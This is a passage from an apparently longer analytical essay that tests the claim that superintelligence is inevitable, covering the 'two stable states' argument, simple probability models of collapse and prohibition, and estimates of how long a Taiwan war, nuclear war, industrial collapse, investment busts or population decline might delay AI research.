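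The number of potential builders also depends on how much computing power the work requires. Today only a company or state with access to enormous data centres can compete at the frontier. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let many more actors build a superintelligence on widely available hardware. An agreement between two governments could cover nearly all the serious developers today, but it would cover a smaller share as the necessary hardware became cheaper.

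## Check the claim that only two states are stable

Another argument for eventual superintelligence requires only enough time, not rivalry or any other particular motive. It holds that a species with human-level intelligence can make weapons that could wipe it out, and may soon be able to make minds better than its own, so sooner or later it will either destroy itself or build superintelligence. On this view, extinction and superintelligence are both stable states, which a civilisation does not leave once it has entered them, and everything in between is temporary.

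If only two states are stable, nobody has to explain why each particular war, collapse or prohibition must end. A ban that lasted five centuries would just be a slow part of the transition to one of those states.

### Extinction or Singularity

The idea grew out of writing about the Singularity in the 1990s. Vinge wrote in *Technological Singularity*, a version of his 1993 essay, that if people can build a machine equal to a human, they can almost certainly build more intelligent ones soon after. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied a similar thought to whole civilisations in a September 1998 e-mail discussion. In *Re: Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) described the world as dynamically unstable, with powerful forces making it more so. He wrote that people could choose only between a Singularity and death in a nuclear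 war or a "nanowar", fought with molecular machines. He called these outcomes "the two stable states" and added that the universe is full of stable things.

Most of the reasoning is in the remark about the universe. Unstable states don't last, so after a very long time a system will probably be in a stable one. We can be confident that a pencil balanced on its point will soon be lying on the table, even if we can't say which way it will fall, but only if nothing is holding it up.

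Yudkowsky (2000) gave a longer version of this argument in *The Singularitarian Principles*. He argued that if humanity survived another thousand years, somebody would create an AI or enhance a human brain, whatever safeguards were in place, and that in a million years evolution alone would produce superintelligence. Since accidents can also happen to a young species, he concluded that somebody will eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that people can only choose which comes first.

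The point about evolution is weak, because natural selection favours more intelligence only when it leads to more surviving children. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, had himself observed that extra neurons need more food than their benefits justify, and that human brains had shrunk over the past few hundred thousand years as they became more efficient. He also argued in 2000 that if a species could stay at the human level for ever, an earlier one would have spread across the universe and reached Earth. As with Garrett's great filter, the absence of any sign of aliens has too many possible explanations to support this one. Yudkowsky admitted that he could not think of any life cycle for an intelligent species that was consistent with that absence.

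Yudkowsky made a better argument in reply to Max More, a fellow writer on the Singularity, who had doubted that human-level machines would lead quickly to much more intelligent ones. Yudkowsky first strengthened the objection by noting that all humans have roughly the same intelligence, which might mean that minds of every kind get stuck at about that level. He then answered that genes and the growth of nerve cells, rather than human intelligence, determine how human brains are built. The similarity among people therefore shows where evolution slowed down, and tells us little about where an intelligent designer would. He thought a machine might stay near the human level for a while, but no more than ten years.

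This is a reason to think that machines would pass through the human level rather than stop there, but not that a society must build such machines. People have had human-level intelligence for a long time without building any, and a society that never started building them would have no machine to improve.

In 1998 Yudkowsky also described a society that deliberately put off superintelligence. If a group developed advanced nanotechnology far ahead of everyone else, it could confiscate all other advanced technology and declare a thousand-year holiday, during which nobody aged or became superintelligent. He rated this only "very slightly plausible", mainly because he doubted that nanotechnology would be easy enough to program for one group to gain so much control. Even then, he imagined humanity going on after the pause. He has since described everything he wrote up to 2002 as obsolete, and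 the institute he co-founded now campaigns for a halt.

The best-known recent version of this claim comes from the neuroscientist and philosopher Sam Harris, in his 2016 TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* Harris imagines humanity standing before two doors. Behind the first, people stop improving intelligent machines. He thinks intelligence is so valuable that only something that destroyed civilisation as we know it could stop them, and it would have to prevent progress generation after generation. Behind the second, people keep improving the machines, which eventually become more intelligent than their makers.

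People will either stop developing AI or not stop, so Harris's two doors cover every possibility. His account of the first door is controversial. He describes disasters that would force people to stop, but a society could also decide to stop, and an intact government would be much better able to prevent development from resuming than the survivors of a nuclear war.

### Four futures instead of two

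Bostrom divides the possible futures of humanity into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, a plateau, and posthumanity, meaning a radically changed human condition. The two-state view leaves out recurrent collapse and the plateau, so its defenders have to explain why civilisation could not rise and fall for ever, or level off not far above its present level.

Both patterns are logically possible. Bostrom notes that a closed system with a finite number of possible states must eventually settle into one of them or start repeating itself. Many earlier peoples assumed that history repeats itself, and a long period of progress might be the rising part of a cycle. Bostrom therefore needs to show that neither pattern is likely to last.

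Bostrom observes that every collapse in history has been local, and that other advanced societies survived each one. He finds it hard to think of a plausible worldwide collapse that people would survive but could never rebuild from. If they did rebuild, the new civilisation would either last or collapse in its turn.

For the collapses to continue indefinitely, their cause would have to affect every advanced civilisation, because otherwise one would eventually escape. No civilisation could have a realistic chance of overcoming it, because eventually one would. It also could not kill everyone. Bostrom compares the required cause to a carefully calibrated homeostatic mechanism, like a thermostat that never lets a room get too hot or too cold.

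The usual explanations of collapse do not fit this description. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter argues that societies solve their problems by becoming more complex, that each addition brings a smaller benefit, and that societies which fail to scale back eventually fall. Jared Diamond emphasises environmental damage, such as deforestation and exhausted soil. Either problem could destroy several civilisations in a row, but some societies scale back or replant their forests, and it would be strange if none of a hundred successive civilisations managed it. If each had a 5 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that all hundred would fail is about 0.6 per cent.

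A plateau, in which technology stops advancing, is a simpler scenario. Bostrom considers it implausible that humanity has just reached its final condition, since the past six generations have seen the fastest change in recorded history. If the world economy kept growing as it did in the half-century before he wrote, it would be almost fifty times larger by 2100. A later plateau is more plausible, but something would still have to stop technology at that point, and Bostrom considers three possible causes.

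Physical law would be the simplest barrier, but nothing in known physics seems to forbid a posthuman condition. Technical difficulty would have to be a lasting barrier, not just a delay, and it would have to block every route, including biotechnology and nanotechnology as well as AI. The remaining possibility is a decision to stop, which would have to meet four conditions. Enough people would have to turn against a process that now looks unstoppable. They would have to enforce the decision everywhere, including against other countries and underground movements. The policy would have to survive for tens of thousands of years. And whatever made all this possible could not itself bring about a posthuman condition, as mind control or total surveillance might.

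Permanence is a serious problem, but Bostrom offers a partial answer. In a shorter chapter, also from 2009, he discusses a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level. Unlike Japan under the shoguns, a singleton would have no outside competitor that could force it to change, and new surveillance and policing technology might also protect it from revolt. He therefore thinks a plateau might last longer than a cycle of collapses, since complete stasis is at least consistent with a very stable political system.

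The fourth problem matters much less for superintelligence than for Bostrom's own question, because his posthuman condition covers much more than superintelligence. A society can meet it through one sufficiently radical change, such as enormous population growth, control over what people perceive, or much longer lives. He calculates that people who kept the mortality rate of a 20-year-old would live for about a thousand years on average. A society of such people might well count as posthuman even without superintelligence.

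A world government that used mind control to prevent anyone from building a superintelligence might count as posthuman in Bostrom's sense, but it would be a counterexample to the claim that superintelligence is inevitable. His argument that plateaus are unlikely therefore doesn't by itself show that superintelligence is likely. Some ways of becoming posthuman don't lead to superintelligence, and a few might make it easier to prevent.

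### A model of the long run

A simple model with invented numbers shows what follows if extinction and superintelligence are the only permanent states. In each century, an advanced society has a 20 per cent chance of building superintelligence, a 10 per cent chance of collapsing and a 2 per cent chance of dying out. A collapsed society has a 20 per cent chance of recovering and a 2 per cent chance of dying out. Otherwise, a society stays as it is.

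Let a be the probability that a society which is now advanced eventually builds superintelligence, and c the same probability for a society that has collapsed. Then

a = 0.20 + 0.10c + 0.68a

c = 0.20a + 0.78c

In the first equation, 0.20 is the chance of building superintelligence this century, 0.10c covers a collapse followed by whatever happens next, and 0.68a covers a century in which nothing changes. Substituting c = 0.909a from the second equation gives a = 0.20 / 0.2291, or about 87 per cent. A society that has just collapsed has a 79 per cent chance of eventually building superintelligence.

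Now suppose that an advanced society also has a 5 per cent chance each century of adopting a permanent prohibition. The first equation becomes

a = 0.20 + 0.10c + 0.63a

and the probability falls to 72 per cent. If the prohibition can lapse, with a 10 per cent chance each century, and the society under it still runs a 2 per cent risk of extinction, we need a third probability, p, for a society that now has a prohibition:

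a = 0.20 + 0.10c + 0.05p + 0.63a

p = 0.10a + 0.88p

This gives p = 0.833a and raises the probability for an advanced society to 84 per cent. So a prohibition that lasts for centuries makes little difference to the final outcome, but a permanent one makes a considerable difference, even though few societies adopt a permanent one in any given century.

The table compares these results with those of three other changes to the original model. The 7 per cent extinction risk roughly matches an estimate by the philosopher John Leslie, whom Bostrom cites, that humanity has a 30 per cent chance of dying out within five centuries.

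| Change to the original model | Chance of superintelligence in the end |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Permanent prohibition, entered at 5% a century | 72% |
| The same, but lapsing at 10% a century | 84% |
| Extinction risk of 7% a century instead of 2% | 68% |
| Recovery from collapse at 2% a century instead of 20% | 74% |
| Superintelligence at 2% a century instead of 20% | 41% |

Leslie's figure may be too high. It rests partly on the disputed "doomsday argument", and Bostrom warns that people who think the threats are severe are more likely to write books about them. The figure may also include some risk from superintelligence itself, which the model should exclude because it should count only extinction before anyone builds superintelligence.

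If there were no risk of extinction and no permanent prohibition, the answer would be 100 per cent whatever the other numbers were, as long as advanced societies had some constant chance of success and collapsed ones had some constant chance of recovery. This is the two-state view in its purest form, but the original model can't be evidence for it, because the model assumes that a society can't stay permanently in any other state.

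The results also depend only on the relative sizes of the chances, so we can't use them to estimate when superintelligence would arrive. In the original model, a society reaches one of its two final states after about 630 years on average. If we divided every chance by a hundred, the average would rise to about 63,000 years, but the chance of superintelligence would still be 87 per cent.

Even a permanent prohibition may not be a stable state, because a comet could still destroy a society that has one. If the society's risk of extinction is 2 per cent each century, it will survive under the ban for 5,000 years on average and then die out. Extinction and superintelligence are then the only two stable states, but the chance of superintelligence is still 72 per cent. The other societies either die out early or ban superintelligence and keep the ban until they die out.

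The inevitability claim makes an exception for societies that something destroys first. This exception is reasonable only if the disaster comes before the society has had a fair chance to build superintelligence. If a defender also applied it to a society that refused for 5,000 years before the comet hit, the claim would be nearly empty, because it is supposed to rule out a surviving society refusing for that long.

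### When a chance in every century is not enough

In the model, the chances never change. With a constant chance of 20 per cent a century, the probability of going without superintelligence for n centuries is 0.8 to the power n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. People who say that anything possible will happen eventually usually have something like this in mind.

It isn't true if the hazard, the chance that the event happens in a given period if it has not happened yet, falls quickly enough. Suppose that the hazard is 1/4 in the first period, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third, and so on. The event could happen in any period, however late. The probability that it never does is

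(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × (1 − 1/16) × …

Each factor has the form 1 − 1/n², which equals (n − 1)(n + 1) / n². When we multiply them together, nearly everything cancels, and after N periods the product is

(N + 2) / (2(N + 1))

This is 3/4 after one period and 2/3 after two, and it approaches 1/2. In half of all cases, the event never happens.

A falling hazard doesn't always have this effect. The table shows the probability that the event still hasn't happened under each of three hazards that start at 1/4.

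| Periods | Hazard stays at 1/4 | 1/4, 1/5, 1/6, … | 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 56% | 60% | 67% |
| 3 | 42% | 50% | 63% |
| 9 | 8% | 25% | 55% |
| 99 | almost 0% | 3% | 51% |

When every hazard is below 100 per cent, the event is certain to happen eventually only if the hazards add up to infinity. The series 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 and so on grows without limit, though very slowly, while 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on stays below 0.65.

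Bostrom includes this condition in his argument against recurrent collapse, where he says the pattern will end with probability one unless the chance of breaking out of it approaches zero fast enough. The same exception applies to the chance that an advanced society builds superintelligence. If that chance were 20 per cent in the first century, as in the model, and then halved every century, a society that never collapsed or died out would still have only a 35 per cent chance of ever building one.

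A defender of inevitability might try to rule this out by saying that the hazard never falls below some floor. Any floor above zero makes the event certain if the society lasts for ever, but a society that also faces other dangers won't last that long. If the floor is 0.1 per cent a century and the extinction risk is 2 per cent a century, a society already at the floor has only about a 5 per cent chance of building superintelligence before it dies out.

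### What could make the hazard fall

One possibility is that each collapse would leave survivors with less accessible fuel and fewer readable records, which might make each recovery harder than the last. *Why safety is not safe* opens with a story set in the year 3009, when the oil is long gone. A librarian travels by horse-drawn cart and relies on a rare book that is itself a copy. It is uncertain how much survivors would need the fuel, though, and the ruins would contain plenty of refined metal.

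A prohibition could also become harder to break with time. The first decades might be the most dangerous, while many people still knew how to do the work and remembered wanting to. Later, the inspectors would have more experience, the experts would be dead, and children would grow up thinking of the ban as normal. But computers might become cheaper and easier to hide, and each generation would bring new rulers who might disagree with the ban. The risk of the ban failing could rise as easily as fall, and we couldn't tell which was happening just because the ban had held for a long time.

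The makeup of the population might change. Bostrom gives the example of the Hutterites, a religious group that opposes birth control. Many members leave, but the group has kept growing because the average Hutterite woman has nine children, according to a 1985 study. Over many centuries, a group like this could become a large share of the population. If the fastest-growing groups also disliked thinking machines, society might gradually lose interest in building them. But those groups might not dislike thinking machines, and any that do can change their minds.

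The overall hazard can even appear to fall when it stays the same in each society. Suppose there are a thousand advanced societies. Half have a 20 per cent chance each century of building superintelligence, and the other half never will, because of their politics, their temperament or some local shortage. In the first century, about 100 societies build it, so the overall hazard is 10 per cent. After ten centuries, the societies without superintelligence are the 500 that will never build it and only about 54 that still might. About 11 of these 554 will build it in the next century, so the overall hazard has fallen to 2 per cent.

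The same arithmetic applies to our beliefs about a single society. If we don't know which kind it is, each century without superintelligence should make us suspect a little more that it is the kind that never builds it. A thousand years of peace and cheap computers without superintelligence would be a good reason for this suspicion, but the eighty years of computing so far are not, because computers have improved enormously in that time.

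The two-state view overlooks this because it assumes that every society has the same constant chance. A small chance does become a large one if repeated often enough, but defenders of the view need a reason to think that each century brings a separate opportunity. If one lasting fact about a society, such as the character of its government, determines the outcome in every century, waiting longer barely raises the chance.

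### Is superintelligence itself stable?

Extinction is final for a society, but intelligent life might still evolve again on its planet. Earth had life for more than three billion years before anything like human intelligence evolved, so a planet can go a very long time without intelligence and still develop it.

Superintelligence is harder to classify. Bostrom allows that a posthuman civilisation could later return to a human condition. He suggests that the yearly chance of this might decline once the civilisation had survived inventing its most dangerous technologies and had settled other planets. That is plausible, but it would mean that posthumanity becomes more stable with age, not that it is permanent from the start.

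Yudkowsky's list from 1998 includes stranger ways for a superintelligence not to last. It might leave this universe because it finds it inhospitable and easy to escape, and humanity would carry on almost as before. Or it might conclude that no goal has any value and stop doing anything. He gave both a moderate probability, though he had no way to measure it. A more ordinary possibility is that people switch the machine off while they still can. All three cases would return the world to human-level intelligence without a superintelligence, and the survivors might build another or decide not to.

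It also isn't obvious that superintelligence should count as one state. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the things that would still be undecided include whether AI seizes power, whether the people who control it do, what new weapons appear, and which laws and norms people establish. One of these futures might last for a billion years, while another might end in a war within a decade. They are grouped together only because each contains a superintelligence, and we can't infer much about their stability from that.

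This is a bigger problem for the view that only two states are stable than for the claim that superintelligence is inevitable. The inevitability claim is only that a society will build a superintelligence, which would still be true if the makers switched it off after a week.

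## Estimate how long war or collapse could stop it

In the long-run model, a collapsed society had a 20 per cent chance of recovering each century, but that number was made up. A better estimate starts from what a particular disaster would destroy and how quickly people could replace it.

Frontier AI development needs chip factories, electricity, skilled people, data, knowledge and money. Estimating how long an event would stop it means working out how much of each the event would destroy, finding how long each loss would take to replace, and taking the longest time. Suppose new factories take five years, training new engineers takes three and raising the money takes two. If all this can happen at once, the work stops for five years.

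Recovery times add up when one job has to wait for another. A chip factory needs a steady supply of electricity, so a country that takes eight years to repair its power grid and then five to build the factory waits thirteen. If some factories survive, the work may only slow down, which weakens the inevitability claim less than a complete stop would.

### A war over Taiwan

Factories in Taiwan make about 90 per cent of the advanced logic chips that AI requires, according to *All-In on AI*, a 2026 analysis from the Washington think tank Stimson. TSMC, which manufactures chips that Nvidia and others design, owns nearly all of these factories. AI companies also depend on Taiwan for much of the equipment around the chips. Nvidia's new Vera Rubin platform relies on 150 suppliers there, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* reported in September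 2026.

The Dutch company ASML is another bottleneck. Stimson's *Semiconductor nationalism and the global chip supply chain* describes it as the only source of the lithography machines that print patterns on leading-edge chips. A war confined to Taiwan would leave ASML's factory in the Netherlands intact, so new chip plants elsewhere could still get machines, but only as fast as ASML could build them.

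TSMC announced its first factories in Arizona in 2020, and the first of them reached high-volume production in late 2024, according to Michigan Public (2025). That took about four years, even though TSMC knew more than any other company about building such factories and could send its own engineers from Taiwan. After an invasion of Taiwan, TSMC's competitors would probably have to build without those engineers, although their governments might waive planning rules and pay for almost anything.

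The United States is trying to reduce its dependence on Taiwanese chips before any war starts. The Trump administration wants American factories to meet 40 per cent of the country's demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term. But the Taiwanese economist Lien Hsien-ming expects less than 15 per cent of TSMC's most advanced production to be in the United States by 2029, according to IntelliNews' *Limited shift of TSMC's advanced chips to US expected* (2026). The administration could meet its target even if Lien is right, because the target is a share of American demand and his forecast is a share of TSMC's output. Either way, most of the world's supply would still come from Taiwan.

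Suppose a war ended all Taiwanese production and left the world with 10 per cent of its former output. If the remaining factories could double their output every two years, they would need 6.6 years to return to the old level. If 25 per cent of output survived, they would need four years. Moving factories abroad in peacetime therefore shortens the delay, even if most of them stay in Taiwan.

Published estimates vary much more widely than this. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites a report that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a prediction that world production of microprocessors would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The estimates may differ partly because the first is about technology and the second is about volume, and a rival could learn to make a chip as good as TSMC's long before it could make as many.

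Companies might also struggle to pay for new factories if the loss of chips caused a depression. The Baker Institute (2024) warned that a major interruption in the chip supply after a Chinese annexation of Taiwan could cost the world economy at least as much as the Second World War did.

### What the existing chips could still do

If the factories were lost, the chips already in use would keep working, and most of them are far from Taiwan. In 2025 Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in their worldwide dataset of AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. Model files are even safer. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and people all over the world have downloaded open-weight models of about this size.

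Chips wear out. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 of them, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days. If every fault had ruined a chip, Meta would have lost about 9 per cent of them a year. At that rate, half the world's AI chips would still work after seven years.

The surviving factories would also make some new chips. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity was growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, 70 per cent of the capacity at any time is less than a year old. If yearly production fell to a tenth, new chips would add about 7 per cent to the stock each year. That would almost replace the chips that failed, so the world's total would stay roughly level.

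Researchers could spend this period improving their algorithms. Anson Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. Some of that progress depended on experiments with ever larger machines, so it would slow down without them. But even if each halving took twice as long, five years of progress on existing hardware would cut the computing power needed by a factor of about 13. A war would therefore slow AI research considerably without stopping it, unless software research depends on new hardware more than this estimate assumes.

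All this assumes that the fighting stays near Taiwan. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* points out that China might invade for reasons unrelated to AI, in which case American data centres might not be targets. They would be more likely targets in a war about AI. Lawfare suggests that if Chinese leaders thought the United States was close to a breakthrough, they could look for ways to slow it down, and Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would itself make war more likely. The buildings could be replaced quickly, since xAI put up a data centre with 100,000 chips in 122 days in 2024, but the chips could not, because the factories that made them would be gone too.

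### Wars that sped up computing

I. J. Good, who later described the intelligence explosion, spent much of the Second World War breaking German codes at Bletchley Park. In 1944 his colleagues began using Colossus, an electronic computer that Post Office engineers had built in less than a year. The United States Army paid for ENIAC, a machine with about 18,000 vacuum tubes, because it needed to calculate the paths of artillery shells. Probably no one else would have paid for either machine in 1943.

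The war also held back some of the work. John Atanasoff left an unfinished electronic computer in Iowa in 1942 to work for the navy, and bombs destroyed Konrad Zuse's Z3 computer in Berlin in 1943. Britain kept Colossus secret until the 1970s, so few engineers could learn from it. On balance, though, the war probably helped. In a 2007 study of computing since the nineteenth century, the economist William Nordhaus found that progress abruptly became much faster around the time of the war.

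The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes a stronger claim. He has argued since the 1990s that the computing power a dollar can buy has grown exponentially since about 1900, and that neither the world wars nor the Great Depression visibly changed the trend. This is good evidence against interruptions that last for decades, but a shorter one could easily go unnoticed on his charts. If computing power per dollar normally doubles every two years, a complete stop for five years would leave it about 5.7 times lower than it would otherwise have been, which is hard to see on a chart that covers more than a dozen powers of ten.

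The wars Kurzweil discusses also left the most important factories intact. Vacuum tubes came from the radio industry, which had plants in several countries, and enemy bombers could not reach the American ones. A war over Taiwan would be fought where the most important chip factories are. It would give governments a strong reason to fund AI, as they funded ENIAC, but the factories would be harder to replace than the money.

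### Nuclear war

A large nuclear war would destroy nearly everything on the list at once. Almost all the leading AI companies and chip factories are in the United States, China, or countries that would probably be drawn into a war between them. Farming might fail even in countries that no missile hit. In a 2022 study in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that smoke from a war between the United States and Russia could block enough sunlight to starve more than five billion people within two years. They assumed that countries would stop trading food, and their estimate depends on how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere, which scientists dispute.

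A catastrophe might kill most people, but killing everyone would be very difficult. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, Luisa Rodriguez considers one that kills 90 per cent of the population, wrecks infrastructure and causes a nuclear winter. She finds it very unlikely that the 800 million survivors would die out within a generation. They would have leftover food and tools at first, the climate would recover within about a decade, and one to two billion people already live by subsistence farming. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not only once the population falls to somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000.

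A simple calculation explains this confidence. Suppose that eight million people survive in 800 separate groups of 10,000, and that each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. The chance that they all die out is 0.99 to the power 800, or about one in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 it is 45 per cent, and with eight groups of a million it is 92 per cent, though Rodriguez finds it implausible that such large groups would be so fragile.

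The calculation treats each group's fate as independent of the others. If there were a 10 per cent chance that one cause, such as a persistent disease, would kill all the groups, the risk of extinction would be at least 10 per cent however many groups there were. Rodriguez recognises that any such connection would make the true risk higher, but points out that droughts, storms and local wars rarely strike everywhere at once.

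Survivors could take much longer to resume AI research than to secure their food supply. Some countries in the Southern Hemisphere might keep their power stations, universities and a few data centres. They would also have copies of today's open-weight models, which engineers could consult for as long as they had computers to run them. But none of these countries makes leading-edge chips.

South Korea shows how quickly a country can learn to make chips. Samsung decided to mass-produce memory chips in 1983 and led the world in them about ten years later. But Samsung could buy its chipmaking machines from Japan and the United States and sell its chips to the whole world. Survivors of a nuclear war would have to make the machines too, and ASML's most advanced ones contain about 100,000 parts from thousands of suppliers. The industry took nearly 70 years to get from the first integrated circuit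 to today's chips. The survivors would know what to aim for, but they would have fewer people and poorer customers. If at least one industrial region survived, a delay of 30 to 100 years seems a reasonable guess.

### If industry collapsed everywhere

The delay would be longer if no industrial region survived. *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, a video by the channel A Happier World, summarises a chapter on this case from the philosopher William MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. If 99 per cent of humanity died, the 80 million survivors would be about as many people as were alive in 2500 BC, but they would have far better tools and most of the world's knowledge. The video concludes that they would probably rebuild industry, though returning to the present level could take centuries.

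One of its examples is Hiroshima, where the atomic bomb killed about 140,000 people and damaged 90 per cent of the buildings. Yet a bank reopened and some trains ran again within days, and the population recovered within a decade. The recovery is encouraging evidence of how people behave after a disaster. But the rest of Japan could send food, materials and new residents, and no unaffected region would be left to do that after a worldwide collapse.

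A city's population is a poor measure of technology. Rome did not regain its ancient population until the 1930s, some 1,400 years after its decline, but European builders and engineers had surpassed the Romans in most respects long before then.

The philosopher Toby Ord is also optimistic. In *The Precipice* (2020), he observes that civilisation has arisen independently at least seven times, and argues that survivors would find it easier to rebuild than their ancestors found it to build, because they would have domesticated crops and animals and could reforge iron from old railings, which takes less work than smelting it from ore. Haydn Belfield, who wrote a chapter on the subject for *How Worlds Collapse*, thinks a collapse is unlikely to be permanent but does not rule it out. He thinks the more important question is which political and ethical systems would dominate the recovered world.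 Both questions matter for the inevitability claim, because a society could regain all its technology under a government that forbids building superintelligence.

Definitions of recovery vary. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* finds no standard definition and proposes that a civilisation has recovered when its technology could again cause its own collapse. A society with nuclear weapons but no computers would meet that test. *Update on civilizational collapse research* defines recovery as regaining the technology of the 1950s within 500 years, and expects survivors to manage this if less than 90 per cent of the population has died. Our society took about 75 years to get from the 1950s to the present, so survivors who needed the full 500 years and then advanced at the same speed would reach today's level after about 575 years.

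Jehn (2024) estimated from historical data that recovering from a much deeper collapse, back to hunting and gathering, would take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. That includes about 2,000 years to get from foraging to established farming, 2,500 more to reach a complex pre-industrial society, and another 500 to reach a modern economy. The 2,500-year figure comes from records of 23 regions. The 500-year figure is rougher and is based on the decline in the share of people who worked in agriculture, which began in Europe in about 1500.

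Jehn's total assumes that every step succeeds, which he doubts. Modern humans lived for most of 200,000 years without farming, so the first step may require an unusually stable climate. People have taken the second step many times. The third has happened only once without outside help, so nobody can say how likely it would be to happen again.

However, the survivors would not have to rediscover everything. Jehn mentions that China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80 per cent to 25 per cent in 50 years, because it could use technology that industrial countries already had. He thinks survivors would lack this advantage, but they would have part of it through books, ruined machines and the knowledge that such machines had once worked. Books explaining germs, fertiliser and electric motors could save many centuries of trial and error, if enough people could still read them and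 spare the time from growing food.

### Industry without easy coal

Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding civilisation, points to another obstacle, the lack of easily accessible fuel. Britain's industrial revolution ran on coal mined close to the surface, and people have since burned most of the easiest coal and oil to extract. In a 2015 essay, Dartnell concluded that an industrial revolution without coal would be very difficult at the least. The A Happier World video likewise warns that 80 million survivors would find it incredibly hard to industrialise if coal were difficult to reach.

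An acre of managed woodland yields about as much heat each year as a ton of coal. The economic historian E. A. Wrigley calculated that by 1850, replacing the coal that England and Wales burned would have taken woodland covering one and a half times their combined area.

But a world of 80 million people would not be crowded, as Victorian Britain was. The average American uses about as much energy in a year as ten tons of coal contain, which by Wrigley's measure would take about four hectares of woodland to supply. Eighty million people could use energy at that rate with 320 million hectares, about 8 per cent of the world's present forests. A billion people would need all of those forests, so they would need other sources of power by then.

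The calculation is too generous, because many forests grow slowly and wood is expensive to move without railways. But it does show that a lack of easy fuel need not stop a small society from starting again. Dartnell himself suggests that a region with fast rivers and large forests, such as Scandinavia or Canada, might manage with hydroelectric power and charcoal. Brazilian ironmakers still use charcoal on an industrial scale. Ord adds that the coal in abandoned mines would be easier to reach than coal was in the eighteenth century. A shortage of easy fuel could add centuries to a recovery, but it would make the collapse permanent only if no region found a way around it.

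### Investment busts

An investment bust is a much milder interruption, because it destroys only money. Funding for AI has collapsed twice, in periods that people in the field call AI winters. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning report on the field for the British government, which cut its support. The American military's research agency also cut its funding at about the same time. Money returned in the early 1980s, largely for "expert systems", programs that followed rules written by specialists. The market for the special computers that ran many of these programs collapsed in 1987, and funding stayed scarce into the 1990s.

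The two AI winters each lasted between five and ten years, and neither stopped the research. Werbos described backpropagation just as the first winter began. During the second, Yann LeCun and others trained neural networks to read handwritten digits, and banks later used the technique to process cheques. Computers also kept improving because businesses and households bought them for other reasons. When funding for neural networks returned in the 2010s, researchers could use graphics chips whose development video-game players had paid for.

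The next bust might do more damage to chip development, because AI companies are now the main customers for the most advanced chips. If they ran out of money, chipmakers would have less reason to develop better ones. But the existing data centres would survive. Creditors would sell them, and researchers might be able to rent them cheaply. The same happened with optical fibre after the crash of 2000. The Nasdaq took 15 years to regain its peak, but in the meantime companies used the cheap fibre to build much of the modern internet.

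A bust could last longer than the AI winters if investors lost enormous sums and the technology also stopped improving. But governments that feared their rivals would probably keep some of the work going. A bust could stop the work for a century only if every investor and government stayed uninterested that whole time, even as the cost of trying again fell.

### Falling populations

A shrinking population could cause a slower interruption, and possibly a permanent one. In a 2022 article, the economist Charles Jones studied what happens to knowledge when people produce all new ideas and there are fewer of them every year. In a simple version of his model, knowledge can never exceed

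A_max = A₀ · (1 + βg/η)^(1/β)

where A₀ is the present stock of knowledge, g its present growth rate, η the rate at which the population shrinks, and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If knowledge now grows by 2 per cent a year, the population shrinks by 1 per cent a year and β is 3, the stock of knowledge never even doubles. It levels off at about 1.9 times its present size while the population dwindles towards nothing.

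Here too, the chance of a discovery falls each year, so even unlimited time is not enough. But the ceiling depends heavily on how fast the field is advancing when the decline begins. If knowledge about AI software were growing by 100 per cent a year and β were 1, the ceiling would be 101 times the present level, which might be more than enough.

The decline would also be slow. The United Nations projected in 2024 that the world's population would peak in the 2080s at a little over ten billion. If it then fell by 1 per cent a year, it would take about 230 years to reach one billion, roughly the population in 1800. Groups with large families, such as the Hutterites, might reverse the decline before then.

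More importantly, the ceiling exists only because people do all the research. The equation that Chan and colleagues use for AI software has the same form as Jones's, except that AI supplies the labour. Once machines can do most research, the number of people hardly limits it. A falling population would therefore prevent superintelligence only if AI stalled for centuries at a level where it still needed many human researchers.

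### How long each event might last

The lengths in the table are rough estimates of how many years people would need to regain the level of AI research they had before the event, assuming that survivors want to regain it.

| Event | Likely length | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Investment bust | Slowdown of 5 to 10 years | Chipmakers keep improving chips without as much money from AI |
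| War confined to Taiwan | Slowdown of 2 to 15 years | Data centres and chip factories elsewhere survive |
| War that also destroys data centres and chip factories elsewhere | 5 to 20 years | The countries that make chipmaking machines can still trade |
| Nuclear war that spares an industrial region | 30 to 100 years | Survivors there can feed themselves and rebuild the chip industry |
| Collapse of industry everywhere, with farming and books intact | 100 to 600 years | Some region can industrialise without easy coal |
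| Return to hunting and gathering | 3,400 to 8,500 years, if ever | Farming and industry were not lucky accidents |
| Falling population | No interruption, or a permanent one | Machines take over most research before there are too few people to do it |
| Extinction | Permanent | No isolated group survives |

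## Estimate how long prohibition or repression could stop it

A war or collapse stops AI research by destroying things researchers need, which survivors can usually replace. A ban leaves the factories and engineers in place, but a government can renew it for as long as it stays in power. How long a ban delays superintelligence depends largely on how much of the world it covers. Rival states could agree to stop together, one state could suppress the work at home while others carried on, or a single regime could rule the world and suppress it everywhere.

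### A treaty among rivals

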